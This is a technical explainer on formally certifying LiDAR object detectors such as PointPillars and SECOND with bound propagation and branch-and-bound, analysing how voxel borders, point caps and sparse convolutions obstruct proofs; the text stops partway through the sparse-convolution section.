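# Bound propagation through voxelization, sparse convolution and non-maximum suppression in LiDAR detectors

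## How LiDAR detectors turn points into boxes, and what bound propagation does

A LiDAR sensor measures distance with laser pulses and returns a set of 3D points called a point cloud. Many self-driving cars carry one because it works in the dark and maps the surroundings fairly accurately. A LiDAR detector is software that takes one point cloud and returns a list of boxes, each with a class (car, pedestrian, cyclist), a position, a size, a heading and a confidence score. The rest of the driving system uses these boxes to plan, so if the box for a car is missing, the planner may treat the space the car occupies as free.

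Engineers usually judge a detector by running it on recorded scans and counting its mistakes, or by using an optimizer to search for small changes that break it. Neither method can rule out a harmful change. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) gives an example with an image of a handwritten eight. An attack with 200 optimization steps and 10 random restarts failed to change the network's answer, but exhaustive search over the same range of changes found an image that the network classified as a two.

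A certificate closes that gap by proving that a stated property of the output holds for every input in a defined set, or holds with a stated confidence. The standard tool for neural networks is bound propagation, which computes lower and upper limits, layer by layer, on every value the network can take over that set. Bound propagation works for image classifiers and for small networks that classify single objects from their points. A literature search found no deterministic verifier of a complete LiDAR detector. The obstacles are in particular steps of the pipeline, and PointPillars, a simple and fast design, contains most of them.

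### One scan through PointPillars

Lang, Vora and colleagues (2018) built PointPillars, a detector that processes 62 scans per second. They developed it on KITTI, a public collection of driving recordings. To detect cars, they crop each scan to a region extending 70.4 m ahead, 40 m to either side, and from 3 m below the sensor to 1 m above it.

The software first divides the ground into a grid of 0.16 m squares. Each square is the base of a pillar that spans the full height of the scene, and each point belongs to the pillar it falls in. A typical scan has points in only 6,000 to 9,000 of the 440 × 500 = 220,000 pillars, so about 97% are empty. To get arrays of a fixed size, the software keeps at most 12,000 pillars and at most 100 points in each. It picks at random when there are too many and pads with zeros when there are too few.

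Each point then enters the network as nine numbers: its coordinates x, y and z, the strength of the reflection, three offsets from the mean of all points in the pillar, and two horizontal offsets from the pillar's center. Moving one point shifts the mean, which changes the input for every other point in the pillar.

A linear layer turns each point's nine numbers into 64. Batch normalization, which at run time only rescales and shifts each number, comes next, followed by ReLU, the function max(0, z), which replaces negative values with zero. Max-pooling then takes the maximum of each of the 64 channels over all points in the pillar, so every pillar ends up with one vector of 64 numbers, whether it holds two points or ninety. The software writes each vector to its pillar's location in the feature grid, an array with one vector per cell, and fills the remaining cells with zeros.

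From this point on, the computation looks like ordinary image processing. Three blocks of 4, 6 and 6 convolutional layers process the grid at increasingly coarse resolution, and the software scales their outputs back up and stacks them. This convolutional backbone holds nearly all of the network's weights. *Optimisation of the PointPillars network for 3D object detection in point clouds* (Stanisz, Lis and colleagues, 2020) reports 18,752 of 18,784 KiB for the backbone and 2.2 KiB for the per-point network. The per-point network complicates verification far more than its size suggests.

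The final layers do not draw boxes from nothing. They adjust anchors, boxes of preset size and position. A car anchor is 1.6 m wide, 3.9 m long and 1.5 m high, and there are two at each output location, one turned by 90 degrees, which works out at roughly 110,000 anchors. For each anchor the network returns a class score, seven corrections to the box and a guess at which end is the front. The corrections for position and width, for instance, work like this:

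x = xᵃ + dᵃ · Δx  and  w = wᵃ · exp(Δw)

The superscript a marks the anchor's own values, and dᵃ is the diagonal of its base, about 4.2 m for a car. So a network output of Δx = 0.1 moves the box by 42 cm, and Δw = 0.1 widens it from 1.6 m to 1.77 m. The network core consists of the layers that turn the feature grid into these raw scores and box values.

Several anchors around one car usually get high scores, so the raw output contains many near-copies of the same box. Non-maximum suppression (NMS) removes them by keeping the highest-scoring box, deleting the lower-scoring boxes that overlap it too much, and repeating with what remains. The measure of overlap is intersection over union (IoU), the area or volume that two boxes share divided by the area or volume they cover together. PointPillars uses an IoU threshold of 0.5 and ignores box rotation when computing overlap, because Lang and colleagues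 found this much faster and about as accurate.

### What VoxelNet, SECOND and CenterPoint change

*VoxelNet* (Zhou and Tuzel, 2017), which predates PointPillars, also divides the scene by height. Its cells are small boxes called voxels, stacked ten high in a grid of 10 × 400 × 352, or about 1.4 million voxels. The per-point network is a little deeper because it appends the voxel's maximum to each point's features and then processes the points again. Three 3D convolutions then compute every cell of the grid, although more than 90% of the voxels typically hold no points.

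*SECOND* (Yan, Mao and Li, 2018) kept the voxels but replaced those dense convolutions with sparse ones, which compute only the active cells, those the convolution treats as occupied. Only 5,000 to 8,000 of the grid's 1.4 million voxels are occupied, and in the paper's timings one sparse layer with 64 channels ran about 66 times as fast as its dense counterpart. SECOND also fills its voxels in the order the points arrive and stops when it reaches the cap on voxels, so in a crowded scan the order of the points can determine which ones are used.

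CenterPoint, introduced in *Center-based 3D Object Detection and Tracking* (Yin, Zhou and Krähenbühl, 2020), uses the encoder from VoxelNet or PointPillars unchanged but drops the anchors. Its network produces a heatmap of the scene from above for each class, and a cell counts as the center of an object if its value exceeds those of its eight neighbors. The software then reads the box's size, height, heading and exact position from other output maps at that cell. The two-stage version still runs NMS before a second, smaller network, which rescores and refines the best 500 boxes.

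| Detector | Cell size | Cap on cells | Cap on points per cell | Source of boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointPillars | 0.16 × 0.16 m, full height | 12,000 | 100 | anchors |
| VoxelNet | 0.2 × 0.2 m, 0.4 m high | adjustable | 35 for cars, 45 for pedestrians and cyclists | anchors |
| SECOND | as VoxelNet | adjustable | as VoxelNet | anchors |
| CenterPoint, voxels | 0.1 × 0.1 m, 0.15 or 0.2 m high | set in the encoder | set in the encoder | heatmap peaks |
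| CenterPoint, pillars | 0.32 or 0.2 m squares, full height | set in the encoder | set in the encoder | heatmap peaks |

The two sizes for CenterPoint belong to two datasets, Waymo and nuScenes. Waymo's sensor delivers about 180,000 points per scan, nuScenes' about 30,000.

### What there is to prove

A guarantee covers a defined set of changed inputs, called the perturbation set. Three kinds of perturbation set matter for point clouds, and they differ a lot in how hard they are to verify.

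In the simplest perturbation to write down, each point pᵢ may move to any p′ᵢ that differs from it by at most ε in each of x, y and z, independently of all other points. Lorenz, Ruoss and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness Certification for Point Cloud Models*, certified classifiers of single objects against such changes, with ε at about 1% of the object's size, which would be about 4 cm for a car 3.9 m long. In a full scan of 100,000 points, 300,000 coordinates can vary.

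Another set allows up to k points to be added or removed, and added points may land anywhere in the scene. Even with removals alone, there are too many cases to try them all, since there are about five billion ways to delete two points from 100,000.

In the remaining kind, an object turns or shifts as a whole. All its points move together, and a few shared parameters describe the movement. If a car turns by an angle θ around a vertical axis at the origin, each of its points goes to

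x′ = x cos θ − y sin θ,  y′ = x sin θ + y cos θ

and its height stays the same. *COMMIT* (2024) treats sets of this kind for detectors that combine a camera with LiDAR. At θ = 1°, a point 2 m from the axis travels about 3.5 cm. One could cover these scans by letting every point move freely by 3.5 cm, but that set also contains a vast number of scans in which the points scatter in unrelated directions. A proof would have to deal with all of them.

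The property to prove is that the car does not disappear. Take a car with true box b* and class c, a perturbation set S and an IoU threshold τ. Then:

for every point cloud P′ in S, the final output of the detector contains a box b with class(b) = c and IoU(b, b*) ≥ τ.

The good box that survives need not be the same one every time, and may come from a neighboring anchor. The overlap threshold τ can be taken from the Waymo benchmark, which uses 0.7 for vehicles and 0.5 for pedestrians. At 0.7, a box of 3.9 × 1.6 m can shift by up to 69 cm lengthwise but only 28 cm sideways. The nuScenes benchmark instead compares box centers, with tolerances from 0.5 to 4 m. A proof about centers would be easier, but it would allow boxes with the wrong size or heading.

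Research on camera images has mostly proved parts of this property. *VerifIoU* (2024) bounds the IoU of a single box around a runway and leaves NMS to future work. Brückner, Mercado and colleagues (2026), in *IoUCert*, address verification for anchor-based image detectors. The yearly contest for verification tools has also included a detection task, described in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025). It uses a much reduced version of the image detector YOLO, with inputs of 52 × 52 pixels, and checks whether at least one raw box still predicts the same object with a high enough score. NMS can still remove that box, so this check is weaker than the property above. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying the Full YOLO Pipeline*, include NMS and target this failure, which they call object disappearance, but their guarantee is probabilistic.

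### Bounds from intervals

Interval bound propagation is the cheapest way to get bounds. It stores one interval for each value in the network, starting with the inputs. For an affine layer, z = Wx + b, Gowal and colleagues describe each input interval by its midpoint μ and its radius r, half its width. The midpoints and radii of the outputs are then

μ′ = Wμ + b,  r′ = |W| r

where |W| is the matrix of absolute values. Convolutions are affine, and so is batch normalization at run time, so one rule serves most of the network core. ReLU never decreases, which means that an interval [l, u] simply becomes [max(0, l), max(0, u)]. Max-pooling is just as easy: take the largest lower limit and the largest upper limit. The whole computation costs about as much as running the network twice.

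The method is sound, which means that it never declares a property proved when it is false. It can, however, fail to prove a property that is true, and a network with two neurons is enough to show how. Let the input x lie between −1 and 1, and let the network compute a score

s = 0.6 − h₁ + 2h₂,  with h₁ = ReLU(x + 0.5) and h₂ = ReLU(x).

Suppose the detector reports the object whenever s > 0. The inputs to the two neurons lie in [−0.5, 1.5] and [−1, 1], so after ReLU h₁ lies in [0, 1.5] and h₂ in [0, 1]. The output interval has midpoint 0.6 − 0.75 + 2 · 0.5 = 0.85 and radius 0.75 + 2 · 0.5 = 1.75, so s is bounded between −0.9 and 2.6. The proof fails because the lower bound is negative, although the true minimum of s is 0.1, at x = 0. A score of −0.9 would require h₁ = 1.5, which happens only at x = 1, and h₂ = 0, which happens only when x ≤ 0. The bound is loose because interval propagation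 treats h₁ and h₂ as independent, although both depend on x.

In a deep network this loss builds up from layer to layer. Gowal and colleagues still got useful bounds by including the interval bounds in the training objective, so that the network learned weights that keep them tight. Lorenz and colleagues tested this approach on point clouds with the classifier PointNet. PointPillars uses a simplified version of this classifier as its per-point network. With ordinary training on objects of 64 points, they could certify none of the correctly classified objects against point movements of ε = 0.01, even using tighter bounds than intervals. With interval-bound training they could certify 91.4%, but accuracy on unperturbed objects fell from 85.7% to 77.6%. An off-the-shelf detector would probably do no better than the ordinarily trained classifier, even before accounting for problems with cells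 or box filtering.

### Bounds that remember the input

Linear bound propagation keeps part of the lost dependency by bounding each value with linear functions of the input instead of two fixed numbers. Affine layers pass such functions on exactly. ReLU needs a relaxation, a simpler set that contains all its possible outputs. If the input z of a ReLU lies in [l, u] and the sign of z is uncertain, so that l < 0 < u, the verifier encloses the output between two lines:

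αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l),  for any α between 0 and 1.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, describe how the verifier CROWN works backward from the output and replaces each ReLU with whichever line is safe, until only the input remains. In the example, h₁ has a minus sign and needs the upper line, 0.75(x + 1). The other neuron, h₂, has a plus sign and needs the lower line, αx. Together they give

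s ≥ 0.6 − 0.75(x + 1) + 2αx = −0.15 + (2α − 0.75)x.

The bound depends strongly on the slope α. With α = 0 the bound over [−1, 1] is −0.9, no better than intervals, and with α = 1 it is −1.4. At α = 0.375 the terms in x cancel and the bound is −0.15. Verifiers find good slopes by gradient ascent, a refinement called α-CROWN.

The benefit is greatest when one cause moves many values at once, as when an object turns. Lorenz and colleagues bound the position of each point by a linear function of the angle plus a small allowance for the curvature of the path. For the point 2 m from the axis and a turn of up to 1°, that allowance is about 0.3 mm, compared with 3.5 cm for a separate interval. They tested rotations of up to 60° either way around the vertical axis, in steps of 2°, and certified 95.7% of the objects, compared with 54.3% using interval bounds. With rotation around two axes, up to 10°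 each, they certified 73.9%, compared with 3.3% using interval bounds. The effect also occurs outside point clouds. In *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding*, Le, Duong and colleagues (2026) studied a network that decodes images from radio signals, where one unknown phase rotates every symbol. At the widest uncertainty they tried, they certified 192 cases by modeling the shared rotation directly, compared with 19 using separate intervals.

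Max-pooling remains difficult even with linear bounds, because the common relaxation uses a constant upper bound, which again loses the dependence on the inputs. Lorenz and colleagues compute a tighter bound that keeps it. If one input lies in [−1, 0.25] and another, x₂, in [0, 1], the constant upper bound on their maximum is 1, whereas the tighter bound is 0.25 + 0.75x₂. The computation grows rapidly with the number of inputs, so they apply it to groups of at most ten and then pool the results. On objects with 1,024 points, this raised the certified share for rotations of 3° from 28.1% to 37.1%, still far below the 93.5% they reached with 64 points. PointPillars pools at most 100 points per pillar, which is closer to the easier 64-point case.

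### Splitting into cases

When linear bounds are too loose to prove a property, as the bound of −0.15 is in the example, a verifier can use branch-and-bound. It picks a neuron whose input could be positive or negative and bounds the output separately for each sign. Here it can split on h₂. If x ≥ 0, then h₂ = x and h₁ = x + 0.5 exactly, so s = 0.1 + x, which is at least 0.1. If x < 0, then h₂ = 0, the input of h₁ lies between −0.5 and 0.5, and the upper line for h₁ becomes 0.5(x + 1). So s ≥ 0.6 − 0.5(x + 1), which is also at least 0.1. The property therefore holds for the whole range.

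In a large network, the verifier keeps splitting wherever a bound still fails. Once every uncertain neuron has a fixed sign, the network is linear in each case and needs no relaxation. Given enough time, the method therefore always reaches a definite yes or no, and such verifiers are called complete. However, n uncertain neurons can produce up to 2ⁿ cases, and much of the research is about choosing which neurons to split. *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) is a recent attempt at this.

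Fixing the sign of a neuron restricts the inputs, for example to those with x₁ ≥ x₂, but plain bound propagation cannot use such a restriction. Wang and colleagues add the restriction to the bound through extra multipliers, which they optimize along with the slopes. Their verifier ran up to a thousand times faster than branch-and-bound with a general linear-programming solver.

The cases can also come from splitting the input set. *Clip-and-Verify* (2025) describes branch-and-bound in general as dividing the input set into parts and computing tighter bounds on each. Lorenz and colleagues do this by dividing a range of rotations into 2° steps, so 60° either way about one axis makes 60 pieces. The number of pieces grows exponentially with the number of parameters, and rotating about three axes by only 5° either way already makes 125. Dividing the input set is infeasible when points move independently,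 because there are then 300,000 coordinates.

### Why a jump defeats the method

All of this relies on small input changes producing small output ranges. An affine layer multiplies interval widths by at most a fixed factor, and ReLU never widens them, so as the input range shrinks toward zero, the range of every value in the network does too. In the two-neuron example, plain intervals are enough when x is limited to [−0.01, 0.01], because h₁ then lies in [0.49, 0.51], h₂ lies in [0, 0.01], and s is at least 0.09. If a property holds with some margin on the original input, even the crudest method can prove it for some ε > 0, though that ε may be tiny.

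The usual measure of this behavior is the Lipschitz constant, the smallest K for which the output never changes by more than K times the change in the input. Le and colleagues trained their largest decoder in a way that lowered a bound on K from 215.6 to 25.5. Pixel values lie between 0 and 1, so the original certified limit on the decoder's average error, which was above 1, was useless. With this training, the limit fell to 0.08.

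A function with a jump has no finite K. If the term 2h₂ in the example is replaced with one that equals 2 for x ≥ 0 and 0 for x < 0, the score over [−0.01, 0.01] lies between 0.1 and 0.11 for negative x and between 2.09 and 2.1 for all other x. Any interval that contains all these values is at least 2 wide, and the same holds over a range of x a thousand times narrower. A tighter relaxation cannot help, because the function takes values close to both ends of the interval. LiDAR detectors have such jumps when a point crosses from one cell into the next, when an empty cell becomes active in a sparse convolution, and when two overlapping boxes swap rank in NMS.

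## Bounding every stage: points that may change voxel

The most direct way to certify a LiDAR detector is to bound every step from the raw points to the final boxes. Such a proof would cover the software that runs in the car, and its guarantee would have no failure probability. It would not require retraining the detector, adding noise to its input or running it many times per scan.

The jumps at cell borders do not rule this out in principle. If each coordinate of a point changes by less than 8 cm, half the width of a PointPillars cell, the point can reach at most four pillars. The points of a scan can then fall into the pillars in only finitely many ways. For each of these, the computation up to the raw scores consists of affine layers, ReLU and maxima, which a complete verifier can handle.

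Exact proofs over discrete changes also exist in practice. *Exact Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Incremental Constraint Solving* (Liu, Lu and Kwiatkowska, 2025) presents an exact verifier for graph neural networks, which compute a value for each node of a graph from the values of its neighbors. An attacker may delete or add connections, so a node may lose or gain neighbors, much as a pillar may lose or gain points near its edge. For networks that sum over neighbors and attacks of up to two deletions, the verifier solved every task on two standard citation datasets, taking at most 40 seconds per task on one and 120 on the other.

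### How many points are undecided

The trouble is the number of points that can change cell. A point is certain to stay in its pillar only if it lies at least ε from every edge, inside a square of side 0.16 − 2ε. If points are spread evenly over the ground, the share that can leave is

1 − (1 − 2ε/0.16)²

which is 23% for ε = 1 cm and 86% for ε = 5 cm. Voxels have a third pair of faces to cross, and smaller cells make things worse.

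| Cell | ε = 1 mm | ε = 1 cm | ε = 5 cm |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointPillars, 0.16 m squares | 2.5% | 23% | 86% |
| VoxelNet and SECOND, 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.4 m | 2.5% | 23% | 81% |
| CenterPoint, 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.15 m voxels | 5.2% | 45% | 100% |
| CenterPoint, 0.32 m squares | 1.2% | 12% | 53% |

In PointPillars at ε = 1 cm, a car that returns 300 points has about 70 that may change pillar. Each of these has at least two possible pillars, so there are at least 2⁷⁰, or about 10²¹, possible assignments. Running the detector once for each assignment would take about 600 billion years at 62 scans per second. A proof would take even longer, because it needs a bound for each assignment, and computing a bound takes more computation than running the detector.

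Points on real surfaces are spread less evenly than this. The side of a car driving straight ahead is parallel to the grid lines, so if it lies within 1 cm of one, as it does for one position in eight, nearly all the points on that side may change voxel at once.

### A bound for one pillar

A verifier can avoid the enumeration by bounding each pillar over all assignments at once. The literature search found no published bound of this kind for LiDAR pillars, so the one below is derived here, although parts of it have counterparts in the work on graph networks.

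Seen from above, each point can reach a square of side 2ε around its recorded position. For a given pillar, let M be the set of points whose squares lie entirely inside it, and Y the set of points whose squares overlap it only in part. The points in M must be in the pillar, and those in Y may be. Take one of the 64 channels, and suppose that its value for point i after ReLU lies between lᵢ and uᵢ whenever the point is in this pillar. The pooled value f of the pillar then satisfies

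max {lᵢ : i in M} ≤ f ≤ max {uᵢ : i in M or Y}

with 0 as the lower limit if M is empty. The lower limit holds because the must-points are always present and extra points can only raise a maximum. The upper limit holds because no other point can get in. An empty pillar fits the rule too, since PointPillars fills it with zeros and ReLU never returns anything below zero.

Suppose a pillar has two must-points with values in [0.8, 1.0] and [0.3, 0.5], and one may-point with a value in [1.5, 1.9]. The pooled value lies between 0.8 and 1.9. Without the may-point, it would lie between 0.8 and 1.0.

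In PointPillars, as Lang and colleagues describe it, the rows of zeros that pad a pillar pass through the linear layer and batch normalization like real points, so each comes out as ReLU(b), where b is the combined constant term of those two layers. Unless the implementation masks these rows, they count as extra must-points with a known value in any pillar that has between 1 and 99 points. A pillar that may be empty still has a lower bound of zero.

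May-points are common because they also come from neighboring pillars. If points are spread evenly and ε = 1 cm, a pillar with ten points has on average 7.7 must-points and 5 may-points. At ε = 5 cm, it has 1.4 must-points and 25 may-points.

The bound is also loose across pillars. If a single point with the value 2 lies on the border between two otherwise empty pillars, it is always in exactly one of them, so the two pooled values always add up to 2. The bound gives each pillar the range [0, 2], and a convolution that adds them gets [0, 4]. The value 0 would require the point to be in neither pillar, and 4 would require it to be in both. A successful proof would therefore also cover scans in which any of the undecided points are missing, which is a stronger property than required and harder to prove.

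At ε = 5 cm, this probably makes verification fail. A pillar with three points has no must-point about 63% of the time, and all its lower limits are then zero. The verifier would have to show that the detector still finds the car when most of the car's thinly covered pillars look empty, which may well be false.

A verifier could encode the fact that each undecided point falls in exactly one pillar by giving the point a yes-or-no variable for every pillar it can reach and requiring exactly one yes. Liu, Lu and Kwiatkowska encode uncertain connections with similar variables and pass the problem to a solver. Their method slows down for maxima once the attacker may make five or more changes, and they say its main practical limit is that computation grows rapidly with the number of uncertain connections. That growth matters here because a car at 1 cm has 70 undecided points.

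### Offsets to the center and to the mean

The limits lᵢ and uᵢ still have to be computed, which is harder for PointPillars because it feeds each point's offsets into the network along with its coordinates.

The offsets from the pillar's center need not loosen the bounds. When a point crosses a border, its offset jumps from +8 cm to −8 cm, but within any one pillar the offset is x minus a constant. The verifier can therefore compute separate limits for each pillar, using only the part of the point's square that lies inside it. It should also add the weights on x and on the offset before bounding. If a channel has weight 1 on x and −1 on the offset, x cancels, whereas bounding x and the offset as separate intervals would give the channel a radius of 2ε.

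Even if no point changes pillar, moving n points by up to ε each can change a point's offset from the pillar mean by 2ε(1 − 1/n), which for large n is nearly twice the change in the point's own coordinate. If points can enter or leave the pillar, the offset can change far more. Suppose a pillar holds two points on a car's sill, 0.3 m above the road, and one at the edge of the roof, 1.5 m up and within 1 cm of the pillar's border. The mean height is 0.7 m. If the roof point moves into the next pillar, the mean drops to 0.3 m, and the vertical offsets of the two remaining points change by 40 cm, although no point has moved by more than 1 cm. Lang and colleagues note that non-empty pillars generally hold few points, so such large changes are probably common.

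Liu, Lu and Kwiatkowska bound a mean whose members are uncertain. They fix how many optional members leave and how many join, pick the ones that push the mean furthest, and take the worst case over all permitted counts. Their bounds are tight, meaning that some choice of members and values reaches them exactly. In one of their examples, one member is certain, two can be deleted and two can be added, but an attacker may make only one change in total. The mean lies between −1.67 and 3.33 if the verifier ignores this limit, and between 0.5 and 3.25 if it applies the limit. *Verifying message-passing neural networks via topology-based bounds tightening* (2024) had already used such a limit for sums, where it narrowed one range from [−9, 9] to [−4, 9].

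Much of that gain comes from the limit on changes, and there is no such limit when every point in a scan can move. The tight formulas still apply, with all may-points free to enter or leave the voxel, but they give a wide range. They would help more against an attacker who can move only a few points.

A detector without the mean offset would be much easier to bound. Each point's values would depend only on its own position, so the verifier could discard any may-point whose upper limits are below the pillar's lower limits in all 64 channels.

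### Caps on points and pillars

The caps can remove points from the computation even when those points stay in their pillar. When a pillar has more than 100 points, PointPillars samples them at random, and a deterministic guarantee has to hold for every possible draw. Let d be the total number of points in M and Y, minus 100. If d is zero or less, the cap never applies. Otherwise the draw can drop up to d points, possibly those with the highest values, so the lower limit falls from the largest lᵢ in M to the (d + 1)-th largest. With 103 points in M and two in Y, d is 5 and the limit falls to the sixth largest. Fixing the random seed makes runs repeatable but does not solve the problem, because one extra point in a pillar can change which 100 the software picks.

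A typical scan stays well below the cap of 12,000 pillars. But the verifier has to count every pillar that could be occupied at the same time, including empty ones that an undecided point could enter. If that count exceeds 12,000, the software could drop any pillar, including those on the car, and every lower limit becomes zero.

A fixed order is easier to handle than a random draw. Suppose a detector fills each voxel in the order the points arrive and stops at 35 points. A must-point is then certain to be kept if fewer than 35 points that could be in the same voxel come before it.

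The simplest remedy is to drop the caps. *Rethinking Voxelization and Classification for 3D Object Detection* (Murhij, Golodkov and Yudin, 2023) does this for pillars, using every point without sampling or padding. On the Waymo test set, its detector scored 0.679 on a precision measure that takes heading into account, compared with 0.640 for CenterPoint with ordinary pillars. Some of the gain may come from the new encoder and an extra classifier, but removing the caps does not seem to reduce accuracy. The detector still assigns each point to a single pillar and uses the mean, so the other difficulties remain.

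### What verifiers for PointNet have achieved

Once a pillar's points are fixed, the remaining computation inside it is a small PointNet, and researchers have been able to bound PointNets since 2021. Lorenz and colleagues described their verifier, 3DCertify, as the first for point clouds. They tested it on ModelNet40, a collection of single objects in 40 categories such as tables and airplanes. They centered each object, scaled it to fit a sphere of radius 1 and usually sampled 64 points from it. They calculated their rates over the correctly classified objects among 100 random test objects.

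Training had the largest effect in their tests of independent point movements. With 256 points and ε = 0.01, they could certify 3.2% of objects after adversarial training, which trains the network on attacked inputs, and 84.7% after interval-bound training. With interval-bound training, they reached 94.9% on objects of 2,048 points, at an accuracy of 77.4%. Replacing max-pooling with an average also helped adversarially trained networks, raising the certified share from 22.2% to 47.7% at 64 points, because an average is linear and needs no relaxation. In a pillar, this change would probably hurt certification, since every may-point that enters or leaves would shift the average.

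Mu, Ruan and colleagues (2022) built 3DVerifier to handle the complete PointNet, including a small network that 3DCertify leaves out. This network computes a matrix and multiplies the points by it to align the object. The product is hard to bound because both the matrix and the points are uncertain. On a nine-layer PointNet without this network, with 64 points, they raised the average certified radius from 0.0036 to 0.0051 and cut the time for each step of the search from 51 to 8 seconds. The attacks they tried on the same PointNet needed about 0.02 or more, so the true limit could be up to about four times the certified one.

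The results reported for the complete network are harder to believe. For a nine-layer version, the average certified radius is 0.541. If the objects are scaled to the unit sphere, as is usual, every coordinate of every point could move by more than half the sphere's radius without changing the predicted class, yet such a change would make most shapes unrecognizable. The max-pooling bound, as printed, replaces the maximum with the input that has the largest upper limit. This is sound only if the symbol for that input stands for the limit itself. For example, if x₁ lies in [0, 1] and x₂ in [0, 0.9], x₁ has the larger upper limit, but x₂ can still be the maximum.

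Xiao, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Towards General Robustness Verification of MaxPool-based Convolutional Neural Networks*, found a simpler bound for max-pooling, which they call MaxLin. Let xᵢ be the input with the largest upper limit uᵢ, and let uⱼ be the second-largest upper limit. Unless xᵢ is certain to be the maximum, in which case the bound is xᵢ itself, they use

max ≤ uⱼ + (xᵢ − lᵢ)(uᵢ − uⱼ)/(uᵢ − lᵢ).

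For the earlier example with inputs in [−1, 0.25] and [0, 1], this gives 0.25 + 0.75x₂, the same bound that 3DCertify finds with a much longer computation. The formula works for any number of inputs, so there is no need to pool in groups of ten. Xiao and colleagues compared the two verifiers on ordinarily trained PointNets at ε = 0.005:

| Points per object | Certified, 3DCertify | Certified, MaxLin | Seconds per object, 3DCertify | Seconds per object, MaxLin |
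|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 74.0% | 74.0% | 18 | 11 |
| 32 | 58.5% | 64.6% | 35 | 18 |
| 64 | 40.7% | 47.7% | 96 | 37 |
| 128 | 11.4% | 14.8% | 207 | 86 |
| 256 | 4.5% | 4.5% | 495 | 200 |

MaxLin is faster throughout and often better, but neither verifier can prove much with 256 points. Sarker, Ahmad and Dwyer (2023), in *PCV*, also present a verifier for PointNet, but they measure how far accuracy falls when they shift the points in a harmful direction and add noise. This is an attack test and proves nothing about changes they did not try.

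These results provide little information about a full scene. PointPillars has only one linear layer before pooling, while the PointNet that Lorenz and colleagues certified has five, so bounding the inside of a pillar should be easier. The hard part is determining which points are in the pillar. This problem does not arise in object classification, because all the points always go into the same maximum.

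The tests also start from an object already cut out and centered. Lorenz and colleagues did not test shifts because centering cancels them, but a detector has to report where the car is. After pooling, their classifier has three layers and picks one of 40 labels, while PointPillars still has to run its whole convolutional backbone and then score roughly 110,000 anchors.

### Splitting only at the borders

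The 2⁷⁰ figure is a worst case. Branch-and-bound could split on one undecided point at a time, bound everything else with the must/may rule and stop as soon as the property holds. The order of the splits matters a lot. *Robustness Verification of Graph Neural Networks Via Lightweight Satisfiability Testing* (2025) describes such a search over uncertain connections. One of its rules is to start with the connection likely to affect the most values. The equivalent in a LiDAR detector might be a roof point that shifts a pillar's mean height.

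Nobody seems to have measured how many splits a real car would need. If settling 20 of the 70 points were enough, a verifier would have to check up to a million cases, which would take about 29 hours at a tenth of a second each. For a very small movement, such as ε = 1 mm, the car has only about seven undecided points and at most a few hundred assignments, so a verifier could check them all.

The reply is much stronger when the car moves as a whole. If it shifts forward or back by up to 1 cm, about one point in eight crosses a pillar border, each at one particular value of the shift. For 300 points, these crossings divide the range of shifts into about 39 intervals, within which no point changes pillar. Similarly, if the car turns by up to 1° either way and all its points are within 2 m of the axis, we can expect fewer than 200 crossings, and so at most about 200 intervals.

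Each of these cases has a fixed assignment and covers only a small range of angles, so the linear bounds that Lorenz and colleagues use for rotation should be very tight. With two shifts and a turn, the crossings form surfaces in a three-dimensional space, which 200 flat surfaces can cut into about 1.3 million pieces. That is a lot of work, but the number of pieces is still far below 2⁷⁰. Voxelization is therefore probably not the main obstacle to a deterministic proof for whole-object movements with one or two parameters.

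### Smooth assignment

The other reply is to remove the jump by changing the detector. Instead of belonging to one pillar, a point could contribute to the nearest four, with weights that fall steadily with distance. Along one axis, the weight for a pillar whose center is at c would be

w = max(0, 1 − |x − c|/0.16)

and the full weight would be the product of the weights along both axes. The four weights always add up to 1. Multiplying each point's values by its weight before pooling makes its contribution fade to zero as it moves away, so nothing jumps when it leaves.

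The verifier then has to bound products of two uncertain numbers, and the rule that Mu and colleagues use for PointNet's alignment step would serve. If w lies in [l, u] and h in [l′, u′], then

l′w + lh − ll′ ≤ wh ≤ u′w + lh − lu′.

For example, a point at the midpoint of the line between two pillar centers, with a value h between 0.9 and 1.1, can contribute anything from 0 to 1.1 to either pillar under hard assignment, for any ε above zero. With smooth assignment and ε = 1 cm, if the point moves only along that line, its weight lies between 0.44 and 0.56 and its contribution between 0.39 and 0.62. This range is about a fifth as wide, and it narrows further as ε shrinks.

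At 5 cm the gain is small. The weight can range from 0.19 to 0.81 and the contribution from 0.17 to 0.89, which is about two-thirds as wide as the range under hard assignment. A steeper weight would match the original detector more closely but would widen the ranges again.

Smooth assignment also loses the main advantage of bounding every stage, which was a guarantee for the detector as built. A proof about the smooth version does not apply to the hard one, so a manufacturer would have to retrain the detector and deploy the smooth version. The literature search found no such detector with a certificate, and it is unclear how much the change would reduce accuracy. Each point would also occupy up to four pillars instead of one, which would increase the computation per scan. In a detector with sparse convolutions, a cell in which a point has a weight of 0.001 may still count as active, so a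 jump can remain even with smooth assignment.

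## Bounding every stage: sparse convolutions whose active cells may change

When a point crosses a voxel border in SECOND, the features of two voxels change, and the set of cells that the following sparse layers compute may also change.

### Ordinary and submanifold sparse convolution

*Submanifold Sparse Convolutional Networks* (Graham and van der Maaten, 2017) defined both kinds of layer that SECOND uses. An ordinary sparse convolution computes an output cell if at least one cell in its window is active, and treats inactive cells in the window as zeros. The active region therefore grows with every layer. With windows three cells wide, a single active cell becomes 3ᵈ cells after one layer and 5ᵈ after two, where d is the number of dimensions, so in 3D it becomes 27 and then 125 (Graham, Engelcke and van der Maaten, 2017, *3D Semantic Segmentation with Submanifold Sparse Convolutional Networks*).

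A submanifold sparse convolution computes an output cell only if the cell at the center of its window is active, so the active cells stay the same through any number of such layers. But information cannot pass between two groups of active cells separated by a wide enough gap, so networks also need some ordinary sparse convolutions. In SECOND, Yan and colleagues use two phases, each with several submanifold layers followed by one ordinary sparse convolution that reduces the resolution in height. Once the grid is only one or two cells high, SECOND converts it to a dense feature grid and uses standard convolutions for the rest of the network.

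For output cell j, either kind of layer computes

yⱼ = aⱼ · ReLU(Σₖ Wₖ xⱼ₊ₖ + b)

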